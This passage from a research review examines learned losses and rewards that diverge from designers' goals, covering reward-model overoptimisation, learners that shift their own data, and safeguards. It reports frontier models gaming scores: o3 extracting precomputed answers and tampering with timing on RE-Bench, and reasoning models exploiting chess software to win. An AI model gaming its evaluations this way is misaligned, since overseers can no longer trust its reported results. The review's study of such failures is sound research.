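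Critics reply that this argument leaves out the most important agents, those that can predict the consequences of their actions. Such an agent could also predict its reward and plan to get it. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about people who do this.

Another reply is that the loss matters even if it never becomes the model's aim. Gradient descent may remove bad behaviour that gets a high loss, but it will leave in place or strengthen bad behaviour that gets a low one. A low loss across many varied situations is also some reason to expect a low loss in the next one. Some researchers also want to keep the two alignment problems separate because they need different fixes. If the reward favours the wrong behaviour, it needs to be replaced, whereas a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons may need different training environments.

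Turner's argument applies well to loss function learning, since the outer loop scores a loss by the network it trains rather than by how closely the loss resembles the goal. But M then has to score the good networks that the search produces better than the bad ones.

### When the best reward differs from the goal

Long before this debate, researchers had shown that an agent can do better on its designer's goal if it trains on something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward function as

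r* = argmax over r of the average of F(h)

where h is the agent's whole history while it learns from the reward r, F is a fitness score for that history, and the average covers a range of environments. This is the two-level problem again, with r in place of φ and F in place of M.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each time step that the animal is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each with its own values for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The animal learned from these rewards by trial and error over 75,000 steps. The table shows the best reward function they found.

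| State of the animal | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

When the animal is hungry, the best reward function gives it 0.04 less reward if it is also thirsty, even though thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Some reward functions did better than all those based only on hunger, and every one that did penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the animal was rarely thirsty but ate less.

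A likely reason is that the benefit of drinking comes late. The animal has to drink, cross the grid and eat before its fitness rises, and a slow learner takes a long time to connect the drink with the meal. The penalty makes the benefit immediate.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such rewards help because they make up for the agent's limitations. Their simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but in one version the bird cannot see a worm until it is standing on it. The best reward they found was

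0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action that it took one step ago earns no bonus, and one that it last took ten steps ago earns 90% of the full bonus.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Trains on a reward for worms only | 0.01 |
| Trains on the best reward found | 74.5 |
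| Keeps track of where it has already looked | 115.3 |

The bird ate thousands of times as many worms when most of its reward came from novelty. In another version, it could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead, and a novelty bonus also helped. The benefit disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to find a route to the worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

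These experiments don't count the computation needed to find the reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues later called such results "weak mitigation", meaning that they show only that a better reward exists.

Gradient descent on a finite dataset is also a limited learner, so a useful learned loss may well differ from the metric. Similarly, in the X-ray study by Autor and colleagues, networks served a decision-maker better when they were not trained on that person's exact costs. But a reward that compensates for one limitation can do harm when conditions change. If thirst no longer stopped the animal from eating, the thirst penalty would only make it take pointless trips for water.

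### What the outer objective leaves unmeasured

A difference between the learned loss and the goal is therefore a failure only when it has side effects that people care about but M does not measure.

Confidence is a good example, because a search that scores only accuracy does nothing to preserve it. The Baikal loss lowers the network's confidence. Suppose two networks each classify 99% of cases correctly among ten possible diagnoses. One always gives its chosen diagnosis a probability of 99%. The other always gives its choice 32%, the probability that minimises the Baikal loss, and gives the other nine about 7.6% each.

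These networks have the same accuracy. But a hospital that investigates any disease with a probability above 1% would investigate one disease per patient with the first network and all ten with the second. An outer loop that used cross-entropy would distinguish them, because the first scores 0.08 and the second 1.17. The hospital could also correct the probabilities after training, but only if someone had checked them.

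Cross-entropy also leaves things out, such as whether most of the errors fall on one group of patients. Every outer objective has gaps like this, and a more thorough search has more chances to find losses that raise the score while worsening something it doesn't measure.

### How optimising a learned reward can backfire

The best measurements of this kind of trade-off come from reward models for training language models. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and its errors matter more as training optimises more strongly for its score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target.

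In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a large reward model, because human judgements are too expensive for a detailed study of the effect. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

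They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score serves as the reward. They measured how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's by the KL divergence between the two distributions. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

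best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α gives the initial rate of improvement and β gives the rate at which the proxy's errors eat into it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. Since d doubles between these two points, the KL divergence is four times as large at the second. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1).

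Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes through the same data did not. Using a larger language model hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

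Random errors alone do not necessarily cause a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and the same variance. Answers with a proxy score of 4 then have an average gold score of 2, and those with a proxy score of 6 have an average of 3. The proxy score is too high in both cases, but selecting answers with higher proxy scores still raises the average gold score. The observed decline means that the errors were distributed differently or that optimisation had reached answers whose proxy scores were systematically wrong.

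The same pattern appears in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that quality rises and then falls.

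Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely push a proxy trained on M comparisons. They analysed a simplified model in which the true quality of every answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The largest possible gain is then roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where K is the limit on the KL divergence. Raising K much above log M brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies about twice the KL divergence but increases the achievable gain by only about 41%.

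Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The results for this proxy therefore show strongly diminishing returns but do not settle the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judgements or by training a language model on the proxy.

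A loss learned through a two-level search has some protection against this decline, because the outer loop scores the trained network on M. If training on a candidate loss goes too far and M falls, the candidate gets a poor score. A frozen copy of a metric, such as Quality-Net for speech, has no such check. But the outer loop checks only M, and only over the length of training used in the search. A loss learned from short trials can still cause the decline in a longer run, and the outer loop can overoptimise M itself when M is a poor measure of the goal.

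### Learners that change their own data

A learner can also raise its score by changing the data used to measure it. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop makes learners more likely to exploit such changes.

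Their main outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, an agent plays a repeated game against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
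| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the inner loop to consider only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. Cooperation here stands for any action that sacrifices current performance to make future data more favourable, which the designers want to prevent.

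Without an outer loop, the agents learned to defect, as intended. With population-based training as the outer loop and a large population, they often learned to cooperate, even though the metric and the inner loop's objective were the same. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round had higher rewards when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them more often.

The other test was a prediction problem with two random numbers that each average zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them fixes the other at exactly zero in the next round. Such a guess makes the next round easier but adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error. Learners with an outer loop often made these guesses, while ordinary training again did not produce them.

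Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with 20 recommenders. In the simulation, showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article use the service less. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but the readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, usually until only one type was left. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training changed their readers more than equally accurate ones without it.

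The experiments demonstrate a mechanism but give little evidence of how often it would appear in practice. Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity to influence readers into the simulation. None of the experiments learned a loss, and population-based training also copies the learners' weights, which gives it more direct control than a search that can act only through a loss. Q-learning, a standard algorithm with no outer loop, also cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs of the game, so an outer loop is not the only cause.

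Most loss searches use a fixed validation set, which the model cannot influence. The danger of departing from the intended goal is greater when a company tunes the loss on live users, because what the model does affects how those users later behave.

### Agents that game the score

The search method also affects what a search can exploit. In TaylorGLO, CMA-ES returns a list of eight numbers, so it can exploit only weaknesses in the metric and the training procedure. A language model that writes and runs code may be able to interfere with the scoring program.

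The evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes gamed the scoring on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One task was to write a faster version of a program for graphics processors. The scoring code had already calculated the correct output for comparison, and o3 wrote code that found this output in the running program, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR found some form of gaming in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, compared with less than 1% on a broader set of software tasks. One reason it gives is that the model can see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

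The behaviour also occurs outside research. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to beat a chess program. When the models concluded that the program was too strong, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

A loss-writing agent could do the same, for example by reading the validation labels or changing the accuracy function. The reported score would then be no evidence of how well the loss works, whereas with overfitting the measured accuracy is at least real.

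### Why a learned loss needs an outside measure

All these problems come from flaws in the outside metric, but without such a metric the search could set the loss to zero for every output. An outside metric rules this out because a loss that is always zero has no gradient, so the network never changes, and its accuracy on a task with ten equally common classes stays at about 10%.

In *Subjective functions* (December 2025), the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman asks whether an agent could choose its own goals without running into this problem. An agent that can define its own rewards could give every situation a high reward. Gershman notes that animals that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not live long, so in nature survival provides the outside check.

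Gershman proposes that the agent should value pleasant surprises instead of rewards. At each step, the surprise is

δ = reward now + γ × (estimated value of the next situation) − (estimated value of this situation)

where the value of a situation is the total reward that follows it, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. When the agent adds up all its expected future surprises, discounted in the same way, the estimates in the middle cancel out, leaving

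true value − estimated value

With γ = 0.9, an agent that gives itself a reward of 1 in every situation has a true value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The difference between this value and the one the agent expects may be large at first, but it falls to zero as the agent learns to expect 10. Rewarding itself everywhere therefore brings no lasting benefit, and the agent has to find something it cannot yet do.

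Gershman presents this proposal without experiments and says that it is not yet a practical algorithm. It would keep the agent's goals from being empty, but would not ensure that they were useful to anyone else. For example, one freely chosen human goal that Gershman cites is a record for visiting 46,495 pubs. A loss that has to serve a designer's purpose therefore still needs an outside measure.

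### Whether any training satisfies its objective

Maier and colleagues argue that even a perfect objective would not be enough. They criticise what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that really does optimise its objective. The trained model's loss on all the situations it might face exceeds the lowest possible loss by

optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

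Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best parameters. Estimation error comes from a limited sample, and approximation error from the limits of what the network can represent. None of these can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective only if all three are zero, which almost never happens.

The outer loop adds its own versions of the same three errors to those of ordinary training. A search that stops after 50 generations has probably missed better formulas. With only a few thousand validation images, the search can select a candidate that scored well by chance. TaylorGLO's polynomial cannot represent cross-entropy.

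This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that the errors are large. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million fails to satisfy its objective, but few people would mind. Maier and colleagues therefore turn to recent theorems on Goodhart's law, which concern the difference between the measured score and the true goal. Roughly, stronger optimisation keeps helping if extreme errors in the score are rarer than extreme differences in true quality, but it can become useless or harmful if extreme errors are more common.

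Suppose a search scores a million candidates, and one in 100,000 gets a score that is far too high. About ten candidates will then take the top places regardless of their real quality. A search of only a hundred candidates would probably include no such candidate.

Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human goals have many aspects that a score can miss. They add that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, and conclude that developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise. They argue that agents pursuing long-term goals could eventually cause an irreversible loss of human control.

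The argument is weakest in the step from "some error" to "harmful by default". The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, and no one has shown that real training objectives belong to the harmful ones. Gao and colleagues could also predict much of the decline from smaller experiments, at least when a gold model supplied the true scores. No gold model exists for real human goals, but developers can collect new human judgements during training and stop when these become less favourable. The loss-of-control argument also depends on a capable agent having its own goals, so it matters little for a loss for classifying photographs and more for learned rules that train general-purpose agents.

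### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Limiting optimisation is the most directly tested safeguard, and the results were modest. Gao and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original language model. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping early. Stopping early can avoid the decline in the gold score, but it does not make the proxy more accurate. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

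Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, a way to remove the incentive to change future data. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any changes the first one made. This almost eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the game and the prediction problem, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news simulation.

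When a language model writes the losses, an obvious precaution is to prevent the search from editing the scoring code. DiscoGen goes further by hiding the test files, but Goldie and colleagues did not measure how much gaming this prevents. The difference between METR's two rates suggests that hiding the scoring function also reduces gaming, though the two sets of tasks differed in other ways. None of these precautions corrects a metric that omits something important.

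Several held-out metrics can reveal such omissions. In the Auto Seg-Loss experiments, scoring each loss on all six metrics exposed the damage that the boundary losses did. The extra scores take little computation, since they use the same trained network. A search could also reject any loss that lowers one of the other metrics too far, although those experiments did not test this. A metric used in selection is no longer an independent check, however, and even held-out metrics cover only the failures that someone thought to measure.

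Researchers have constrained the loss mostly to save computation. CSE-Autoloss requires a classification loss to fall as the score of the right class rises. This requirement would have excluded Baikal, avoiding its low confidence but also losing its gains in accuracy. Constraints that tie the loss closely to the metric do not help if the metric itself is flawed. For example, Auto Seg-Loss builds the metric into each loss, but its loss for boundary F1 still produced a useless network.

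The evidence that readable formulas help consists of individual cases where the formula reveals a problem, as with Baikal's penalty on confidence and AV-GRPO's wrong explanation. It is much harder to predict from a formula how a network will behave after thousands of updates. Lu and colleagues could see the hump in DiscoPOP, for example, but they had to train models to find out whether it was harmful. None of these studies measured how often people can recognise a harmful loss by reading it.
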